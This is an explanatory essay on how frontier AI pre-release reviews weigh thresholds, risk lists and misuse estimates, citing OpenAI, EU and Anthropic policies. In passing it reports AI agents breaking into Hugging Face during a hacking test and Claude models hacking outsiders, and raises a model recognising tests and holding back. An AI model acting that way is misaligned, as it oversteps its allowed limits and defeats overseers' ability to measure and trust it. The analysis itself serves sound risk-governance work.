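# Subjective judgement in multi-stakeholder reviews of frontier AI model releases

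## What a pre-release review decides and where judgement enters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Release means giving access to people outside the developer, who may range from a few vetted partners to the general public. Before a release, the developer assesses what harm the model could do, and an assessment made to inform the release decision is called a pre-release review. A multi-stakeholder review includes judgements from several groups with different interests or expertise. Besides the developer, these can include outside testing organisations, government institutes and sometimes others who would be affected by the release.

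These reviews deal mainly with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company judges its own models, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event from past records, as nuclear engineers can for component failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in older industries. It adds that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. Reviewers can therefore test what a model does, but they rely on judgement for much of the reasoning from test results to a verdict.

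### The release options

The choice is seldom a plain yes or no. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a frontier model, there are roughly four practical options.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Use of the model on the developer's servers, for organisations the developer has checked | Watch the use, limit it, withdraw it |
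| General access through the developer's servers | An app, or an interface to which customers' own software sends requests, free or paid | The same, with far more users to watch |
| Open-weight release | The model's parameters (its "weights", the numbers that training has set), to run and alter | Nothing that reaches the copies already out |
| Staged release | Narrow access first, then wider access in steps, with a check between steps | Stop at any step, as long as the weights have not gone out |

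Researchers can study a model far more closely if they can download it than if they can only send it questions, but the developer can no longer see who is using it, and users can disable its content filters. Limiting downloads to approved people is only a partial safeguard, because any of them can pass the files on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022, with a release of the weights planned for later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

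Staged release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while studying possible harms. Today a developer is more likely to stage a release by adding users than by offering larger versions of the model. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company planned to extend access over the following weeks to every approved customer in its programme for authorised security work.

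For a reviewer, the release options differ most in the consequences of a mistake. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than the review concluded, the developer can tighten access or shut it off. The developer can do neither after an open-weight release, so it is more important that the review is right.

### The usual path of a decision

Most developers organise the review around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or no release. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as a classifier that blocks requests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contain such thresholds.

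OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets, and as Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and already during development if the capability is Critical.

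Crossing a capability threshold doesn't decide whether a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum separates the threshold from a later test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. GPT-6 Cyber carries a Critical rating, but OpenAI released it to a restricted group. Thresholds also differ between companies. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common thresholds, with safeguards that every developer would have to demonstrate before going past each level.

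OpenAI has published how it makes release decisions in some detail. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset level of performance that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. They report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. For a model that has crossed the threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists how harm could occur, the measures against each route to harm, how well those measures work, and the remaining risk.

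The group then makes a non-binding recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Deciding by vote, or giving an outside review board a veto, would shift some authority over the release away from the chief executive.

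OpenAI brings in outside reviewers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such review. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026. It sent preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers found that an early variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a changed variant that refused all of them. With the full production safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. The review led to a change in the model within three weeks, but that is a short time to look for risks nobody has yet thought of.

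Other outside reviewers do not use the model. In a methodology review, they check how the developer ran its tests but do not repeat them. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four organisations for longer work inside the company, with access to materials including training data, source code and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

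Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 problems in laboratory troubleshooting, of the sort that stop an amateur from growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer had fixed 50 as the level that would suggest danger. (The figures are invented.) To get from "30 out of 100" to "safe to release", a reviewer has to assume all of the following:

1. The testers drew out everything the model can do. OpenAI itself treats any one-time test as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model. A model may also underperform in a test when it would do better in real use.
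2. The hundred problems resemble the difficulties that actually defeat attackers.
3. Fifty is a sensible place for the line.
4. The threat model is right. A threat model is a stated account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, and with what resources. If the policy has novices in mind and the attacker is a trained microbiologist, help with 30 problems may be all he needs.
5. The model adds little to what he could get without it (the marginal risk).
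6. The safeguards hold up against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and they hold up under the form of release the developer has chosen.
7. No harm outside the test is bad enough to change the answer.
8. The benefits justify the risk that remains, including for people who get the risk and not the benefits.

When reviewers differ slightly on a few of these, the differences compound. A crude formula for the extra attacks per year that a release would cause multiplies three numbers: how many people would seriously try with the model's help, the share of them who would get past the safeguards, and the rise in each one's chance of success. One reviewer puts in 20 people, 5 per cent and 0.2 percentage points. She gets 0.002, or one extra attack in 500 years. Her colleague puts in 100 people, 30 per cent and 2 percentage points, and gets 0.6 a year, which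 is more than one attack every two years. Their estimates differ by a factor of 300, even though they agree on the score.

Reviewers also need judgement to decide whether a high score overstates or understates the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether models could obtain the system administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no security team watching for intruders. These conditions suggest that the result overstates the danger from the public version.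 AISI nonetheless thought the test was more likely to understate what the models could do, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the test network was probably better protected than many real ones.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two reviewers reach opposite verdicts, they may differ over which harms count, what the tests show, how exploitable the capability is, or how much risk is acceptable. More testing helps with only some of these disagreements, so it is worth identifying where the reviewers differ.

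Which harms count is largely a question of value. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison. The two companies could agree on how well a model sways voters and still disagree on whether that belongs in the same review as a pandemic. OpenAI's own threshold also varies with a framework's purpose. The risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Facts also matter, such as whether any plausible chain of events leads to the harm, but they don't decide where the threshold should be.

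What the tests show is a question of fact, though often an open one. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, not Critical, for biological and chemical capability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an independent commentary on the published results, Mowshowitz thought the model probably didn't deserve the Critical label, but he was not confident. He worried partly that the model might recognise a test and hold back. Better experiments could narrow that disagreement without anyone changing their values.

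Exploitability is how easily a real actor could use a model's capability, or a gap in its safeguards, to cause harm. This is also a factual question, but the facts are about people: how many would try, how skilled and patient they are, and how fast defenders respond. Reviewers can't run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would mean carrying out the attack. They argue from partial evidence, such as the Zero Energy test, and honest experts can disagree widely for a long time.

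The remaining question is how much risk is acceptable, and disputes about it are almost entirely about values. A third reviewer might accept every number behind the estimate of one extra attack in 500 years but tolerate no more than one in 1,000. A new biology result could persuade her only if it changed the estimate. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum says that settling acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires inclusive public discussion, a striking concession from a developers' association whose members now make these decisions.

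In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, especially over the burden of proof. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because it could not rule this out. That choice reflects a preference for false alarms over misses, though it reads like a technical finding. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the developer found the capability or failed to rule it out. OpenAI did make the distinction for Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. It first said that the model might reach the Critical cyber level. After more evaluations, it said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it believed the model met that level.

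### What "subjective" means here

Developers leave room for judgement on purpose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the finding that a model has reached a threshold draws on test results but also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", for example evidence on how sound the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the phrase almost word for word. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the wording may change, but the reason for it will probably still apply. A rule that turned a score straight into a verdict would be easy to check, but the company would have to follow it even after someone had shown the test to be bad. Microsoft has also chosen qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and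 Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, METR notes. When a verdict depends on judgement, outsiders can't check it without the reasons behind it.

A judgement is subjective here when it depends on the information and assumptions of the person who makes it. A subjective probability expresses as a number how strongly a person believes that something is true or will happen. Being subjective doesn't make a judgement arbitrary. For example, a reviewer might put the chance that a model gives novices real help at 20 per cent, then see a trial result that she agrees is four times as likely if the model helps as if it doesn't. The result multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by four, which makes them even, so she should now say 50 per cent. If she stays at 20 per cent, she has made a mistake that a colleague can point out without knowing any biology.

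Later events can also prove a judgement wrong. AISI's specialists spent five months building Zero Energy, and its defences were expected to hold for at least several months. Models got through at the first attempt, according to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in an account relayed by UNIAN. A reviewer's probability estimates can also be checked over many forecasts, since about one in five of the claims she rates as 20 per cent likely should come true. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts, produces numbers that can be checked in this way.

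A reviewer can also lay out the argument behind the number. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI calls them an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case would let a critic identify which step fails.

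Catastrophes are hopefully too rare to use for scoring anyone's predictions. Reviewers can score predictions about nearer events, such as whether testers will break a safeguard within 40 hours or whether the next model will cross a given threshold. Someone who predicts these well deserves to be heard on catastrophic risk, but their skill may not carry over to it.

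## Deciding which risks the review will count

A developer decides which harms to test for before anyone tests the model. OpenAI's published list dates from April 2025, more than a year before it released its first GPT-6 model. OpenAI calls each risk on the list a Tracked Category, and for each one its staff write a threat model, set capability thresholds and choose the tests.

A harm that isn't on the list has no threshold, so no finding about it can trigger a requirement. Suppose testers notice that a new model changes voters' minds twice as often as the last one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets no level of persuasion at which the company must add safeguards or hold back the release. An executive may still delay the launch, but no rule requires it, and an outsider who objects can't point to a broken commitment. OpenAI addresses persuasion in other ways, such as usage policies and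 misuse investigations, but these have no formal part in the release decision.

### What the current lists contain

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers' lists of risks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Several developers added harmful manipulation or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in 2025. A minority include unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

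The EU has its own list in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but gives developers a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI has signed the code. Its part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

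The table compares these four risks with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (its compliance document, published in May 2026), and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| Risk | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Microsoft (February 2026) | EU Code, specified risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
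| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no threshold | Listed, threat models unfinished | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control | No heading of its own | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Mostly under study, no threshold | Listed | Listed | Listed |
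| Harmful manipulation | Omitted | Listed, no risk tiers | Listed | Listed |
| Discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to mental health | Omitted | Omitted | No threshold | Omitted, but developers must consider them as candidates |

The *Preparedness Framework* departs furthest from the EU's four risks, though OpenAI's newer rewrite of it fills the gaps, at least on paper. But the rewrite sets no tiers (levels of risk that would call for action) for manipulation, although the Code asks signatories to define measurable ones for all four risks. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. That is a fair argument for a hosted model, because an influence campaign shows up in patterns of use more than in any single answer, but it fails for an open-weight model, whose use the developer can't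 monitor.

Anthropic had recently revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons when it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report includes a long analysis of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one of the analysis's eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Every review depends on a similar assumption, and critics can challenge it more easily when the developer has written it down.

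Signatories to the EU Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Developers then filter the candidates, keeping only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Bias against older job applicants might fail the first test because weaker models have the same bias.

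How the Code should treat fundamental rights was controversial during drafting. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, recounts that early drafts put infringements of these rights on the core list, and that the third draft moved them to a category developers need to address only if they find such a risk. The drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the companies that build products on it should answer for rights violations. Human rights groups called this a downgrade. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner in charge of digital policy, opposes the change on legal grounds. It argues that once a model counts as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, its systemic risks are already significant and need no further test of severity. The final Code left fundamental rights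 off the core list but still requires developers to look for risks beyond it. OpenAI's published list so far includes no risks beyond the core four.

### Why developers keep the list short

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone can describe a causal path from the model's capability to severe harm.
- Testers have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
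- The harm could be "severe" by OpenAI's definition.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill using the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure could undo it.

There is a good case for being this strict. A company that sets a threshold it can't measure won't know when a model has crossed it, and staff who must test for forty harms before each release will probably test for most of them badly. A developer can watch for a slow, reversible harm and correct the model, but it can't do that with a pandemic. OpenAI says it made the conditions strict so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. When it published them, some safety experts welcomed the clearer categories (Fortune, 2025), while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns about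 the revised framework.

Because a risk has to meet every condition, a very severe one can be left out for reasons unrelated to its severity. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off the tracked list in 2025, even though the harm would easily meet the severity condition. It did so partly because of physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and partly because the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

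Biased hiring has the opposite problem. Suppose many employers use a model that marks down qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The causal path is clear, and a tester can measure the bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Such bias is far more likely than a nuclear attack, but it would probably fail the last three conditions because the harm consists of many separate losses, employers were discriminating long before 2021, and a court can order compensation.

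Measurability is the hardest of the five conditions to defend as a reason for leaving out a risk, because it depends on the state of testing, and a harm can be serious even if nobody has devised a test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with its Research Category, which covers risks for which it is still developing threat models and tests with outside experts, but it continues to release models while that work is under way.

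### Maynard's orphan risks

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks and later restored it under another name. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and emerging technologies, traces the change in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper he posted in July on his site Future of Being Human. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four categories, with its own scale from low to critical. The 2025 version omitted it. In May 2026 it returned as harmful manipulation, defined somewhat more narrowly, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between. He attributes its return to regulators in California and the EU, who had begun to influence which risks the company named.

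He compared the risks that companies select for themselves with those that regulators select for them, using safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls the difference the "safety differential". Acute, quantifiable risks appear in both sets. Companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires disclosure, but most of their self-chosen frameworks leave it out. He uses "orphan risk" to mean a risk that matters but that no company has organised its safety work to address.

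Maynard infers that four filters determine which risks a company includes in its own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, which would include harms that a threshold of deaths or dollars misses.

The comparison is good evidence of what companies publish but weaker evidence of their reasons. OpenAI gives severity as its reason for dropping persuasion. But a company is unlikely to write that it left out a risk because managing it would help a competitor, so outsiders have to infer that filter. The sample also covers four companies and excludes Microsoft, which has a threshold for manipulation. Maynard's wider definition of risk needs a rule for which risks to leave out, since nearly any product threatens something that somebody values.

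The document written for regulators is not always stronger than the company's own policy, either. OpenAI's entry on manipulation lists the risk but sets no tiers for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the company's own policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

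The paper is a preprint, and Maynard developed the first version over two days with Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies he was studying. He discloses this, and he spent another three days rewriting the text without the model. Readers can check the comparison against the companies' public documents.

### Catastrophes first or present harms first

Many disputes about the list come down to whether a review should start from catastrophes that have not happened or from injuries that have.

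People who put catastrophe first mainly argue that nobody knows how bad the worst case is. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare AI with construction. A bridge collapse may kill people, but not a billion, and the builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Leading AI developers speak of human extinction, and there is no agreement on how likely that is. If the loss could be total, even a small probability deserves attention, and reviewers can't wait for a first case to learn from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that early attention can also reduce the risk, because its size depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models.

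Some people who would put present harms first doubt the probabilities given for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that forecasters have only their opinions to go on, because there are no past extinctions of this kind to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Others object that talk of hypothetical risks draws attention away from harms already under way. Gebru, Bender and colleagues gave the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power as examples in their *Statement from the Listed Authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI Pause" Letter*, a reply to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models.

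Whether an AI catastrophe ranks above a present harm can depend on the disputed probability of the catastrophe. Suppose it would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year if the annual probability is 1 in 100, 1,000 if it is 1 in 10,000, and one if it is 1 in 10 million. A present harm that kills 500 people a year ranks below the catastrophe on the first two estimates and far above it on the third.

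The two sides also accept different evidence. Those worried about catastrophe reason from tests in artificial settings, expert forecasts and arguments about mechanism. Anthropic, for example, judges severe hidden misalignment unlikely partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of experiments with training processes it designed to be adversarial. Those worried about present harms prefer documented cases, such as audits, complaints and court records. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, accusing their chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). The families still have to prove that the chatbots caused the harm, but their claims concern identifiable people, unlike forecasts of extinction.

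Loss of control is a less speculative risk than it used to be. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules the following month, as Constantin reported. Anthropic's Claude models have also hacked outsiders. By Calvin's account, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained those incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked that statement back. A real incident therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that a model went beyond its intended limits and still disagree on whether the cause could lead to a catastrophe.

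Expert opinion gives some support to the catastrophe side. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation to be the most severe, according to the online summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The ten areas of harm they scored included privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, so their ratings reflect more than deaths. Competitive dynamics is absent from every list in the table above. It is hard to see how a review of one model at a time could include it, because testing a model does not measure the pressure between companies to release quickly.

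A single list can include both kinds of harm. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) summarises a paper in which Newman, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley recommend thresholds for eight categories: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They point out that bias and discrimination persist despite years of attention, which is a reason to doubt that developers will deal with a harm just because it is well known.

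If there isn't time to test for every harm, one workable compromise is to list the harms that the developer couldn't correct after the first cases, and test for those before release. A developer can correct biased advice after complaints, but it can't contain a pathogen that has already spread. The list should be longer for an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct the model after release. Under this compromise, some people will suffer the first cases of the harms left untested, and they ought to have some say in whether that is acceptable.

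### Why experts and the public rank hazards differently

Developers often consult specialists about the list but seldom the public, because they assume laypeople misjudge risk. The research behind that assumption supports expert judgement less than its reputation suggests. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) compared how several groups of Americans ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

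The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The lay groups could also estimate deaths, at least roughly. They ranked nuclear power first even though they expected it to cause few deaths in an average year, because they were also weighing other factors. One group of factors, which Slovic labelled "dread", includes catastrophic potential, lack of control, and an unfair split between those who bear the risk and those who benefit. Another group concerns unfamiliarity, including whether the hazard is new, whether people can observe it, and whether its effects are delayed. A reviewer who tells worried citizens that few people will die may therefore not be addressing their concerns.

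Laypeople do get facts wrong. In earlier experiments by Slovic's group, they overestimated deaths from vivid causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. A facilitator can often tell such an error from a difference in values by giving the person the correct figure and seeing whether her ranking of the risks changes. If it doesn't, she probably cares about something the figure leaves out.

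Later studies complicate the contrast between experts and the public. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) found that white men in the United States rated hazards as less risky than everyone else did. About 30 per cent of these men accounted for most of the gap, and they had more education, higher incomes and more trust in institutions. People may find a technology less risky when they have more control over it and more to gain from it, which is a reason for caution about any list of risks drawn up entirely by a developer's staff. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed comparisons of the two groups and found little good evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. Slovic's comparison included only 15 experts.

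OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk are closer to the public's criteria than to a count of expected deaths. They include catastrophic scale, novelty and irreversibility, which are the kinds of thing Slovic's lay groups cared about. A developer that uses these conditions can hardly dismiss the same concerns as emotional when outsiders raise them. The conditions leave out fairness, meaning who bears the risk, who gains, and whether anyone asked them. Laypeople can judge fairness without knowing any virology. The EU Code gives lay interviews, surveys and community consultations as examples of ways to gather information, but doesn't require them.

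### A procedure for setting the list

The organiser of a review can do the following before testing starts.

1. Ask each group for candidate harms separately, so that the developer's list doesn't become everyone's starting point. The EU's five types of risk make a useful prompt. Leave probabilities for later.
2. Write each candidate as a short scenario that states who gets hurt, by what steps, and what this release adds. Merge two candidates only if the people who proposed them agree that they are the same.
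3. Give each candidate one of four outcomes: test it before release, assess it by argument because no good test exists, hand it to another named process, or exclude it. Lack of a test is never enough for exclusion.
4. Record the reason for every candidate that will not get a test, along with the evidence that would change the decision.
5. Name the people who may reopen each entry.

Part of the record for an imaginary hosted model might look like this:

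| Candidate harm | Decision | Reason | What would reopen it | Who may reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Assess by argument | No test predicts the effect of a real campaign | A field trial, or a plan to publish the weights | The outside election specialist |
| Biased hiring advice | Hand to the product team, which reports every three months | The developer can correct it after release | Bias that persists after a correction, or a plan to publish the weights | The workers' representative |
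| Help with writing spam | Exclude | Existing tools already do this cheaply | Evidence that the model makes spam far more effective | Any reviewer |

Reasons for excluding a risk need to be specific enough for someone to disprove. For example, a fraud investigator may know that "existing tools already do this cheaply" is false. "Out of scope" is no use because it only restates the decision.

Some of the EU Code's rules for updating a developer's whole framework would also suit the list. Signatories must record how and why they changed the framework, with a version number and a date. They must also reassess it at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in a model gives them grounds to think it no longer works. A change in the form of release should also prompt a reassessment of the list.

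The power to reopen an entry shouldn't belong only to people who stand to lose from a delay. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help identify the thresholds as well as check them, and the same reasoning applies to the list of harms. Before the release goes ahead, the chair should have to give a written answer to any request to reopen an entry. Once test results start to come in, the people named in the record may still add a harm, but nobody should be able to remove one until the next review, because removing it would otherwise be the easiest way to deal with a bad result.

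## Estimating how exploitable a dangerous capability is

Once a harm is on the list, reviewers have to estimate how likely someone is to cause it with the model's help, and they can't do this from a test score alone.

### Five factors in a misuse estimate

It is easier to see why estimates differ if each reviewer gives five numbers instead of one:

- N, the number of actors who try to cause the harm in a year
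- p₁, each actor's chance of success with the model's full help
- p₀, each actor's chance of success without the model
- s, the chance that the safeguards fail to keep that help from him
- H, the harm that one success does

An actor who gets past the safeguards succeeds with probability p₁. One who doesn't is left with the tools he already had and succeeds with probability p₀. After the release, the expected number of successes a year is therefore N × (s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀). Without the release it would have been N × p₀. Subtracting one from the other gives what the release adds:

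added successes per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

Multiplying by H turns this into added harm per year.

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers agree that ten actors a year would try, and they accept a test result suggesting that 5 per cent would succeed with the model. The first compares the model with web searches and textbooks, which she thinks would give an actor a 1 per cent chance of success. The second points to open-weight models that anyone can already download and puts the chance without the new model at 4.8 per cent. They also disagree about the safeguards.

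| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actors per year | 10 | 10 |
| Success with the model | 5% | 5% |
| Success without it | 1% | 4.8% |
| Added successes per year if the safeguards always fail | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| Added successes per year | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The first reviewer expects one extra success every five years and the second expects one every 500 years. Their baselines differ by a factor of 20 and their estimates of safeguard failure by a factor of 5, so an organiser with time to examine only one of these should choose the baseline. If the developer decided to publish the weights, both reviewers would have to put safeguard failure near 100 per cent, because users can remove the safeguards. The first reviewer's estimate of extra successes would then double, while the second's would rise tenfold.

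The size of the harm can hide a disagreement. If the first reviewer thinks a typical success would kill ten people and the second thinks it would kill 1,000, both expect two extra deaths a year. They agree on the total but picture quite different attacks, and they would probably want different precautions, so the separate factors are worth examining before anyone pools the estimates.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose five of the ten actors are skilled and five are novices. The model raises a skilled actor's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent and a novice's from zero to 7 per cent, which gives the first reviewer's averages of 1 and 5 per cent. If only the skilled actors get past the safeguards, half of the ten get through, as she assumed. But the release then adds only 0.05 successes a year, a quarter of her estimate, because the actors who can get past the safeguards gain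 least from the model. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, the novices get through too, and the release adds 0.4 successes a year. Reviewers should therefore calculate the increase separately for each kind of actor. They also have to state how skilled and well equipped each kind is, as OpenAI did when it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models.

N is usually the least reliable of the five numbers. Nobody has counted the would-be attackers, and the release may increase their number by drawing in people who would not have tried without help.

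### Marginal risk

Marginal risk enters the calculation through the difference between p₁ and p₀. Reviewers of AI models assess it using a framework from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how much open-weight models add to the risk from existing technology or from closed models. The paper gives the example of a study that found language models could produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Unless researchers state what they are comparing the model with, one can call this result alarming and another harmless.

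They proposed six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and applied them to software that automatically searches code for security flaws:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the actors range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have used automated tools to look for flaws for many years.
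3. Describe the existing defences. Software makers run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in several layers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Models can help them too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
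6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk of open models was low for cybersecurity. The same six-step method led to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, victims had already come forward, and users could easily get round any safeguards. The method therefore doesn't always favour release, though companies tend to cite it when they want to relax a precaution.

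Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show a marginal risk. A reviewer can easily mistake missing evidence of marginal risk for evidence that there is none. The framework also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't account for harms that nobody has thought of.

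### Choosing the baseline

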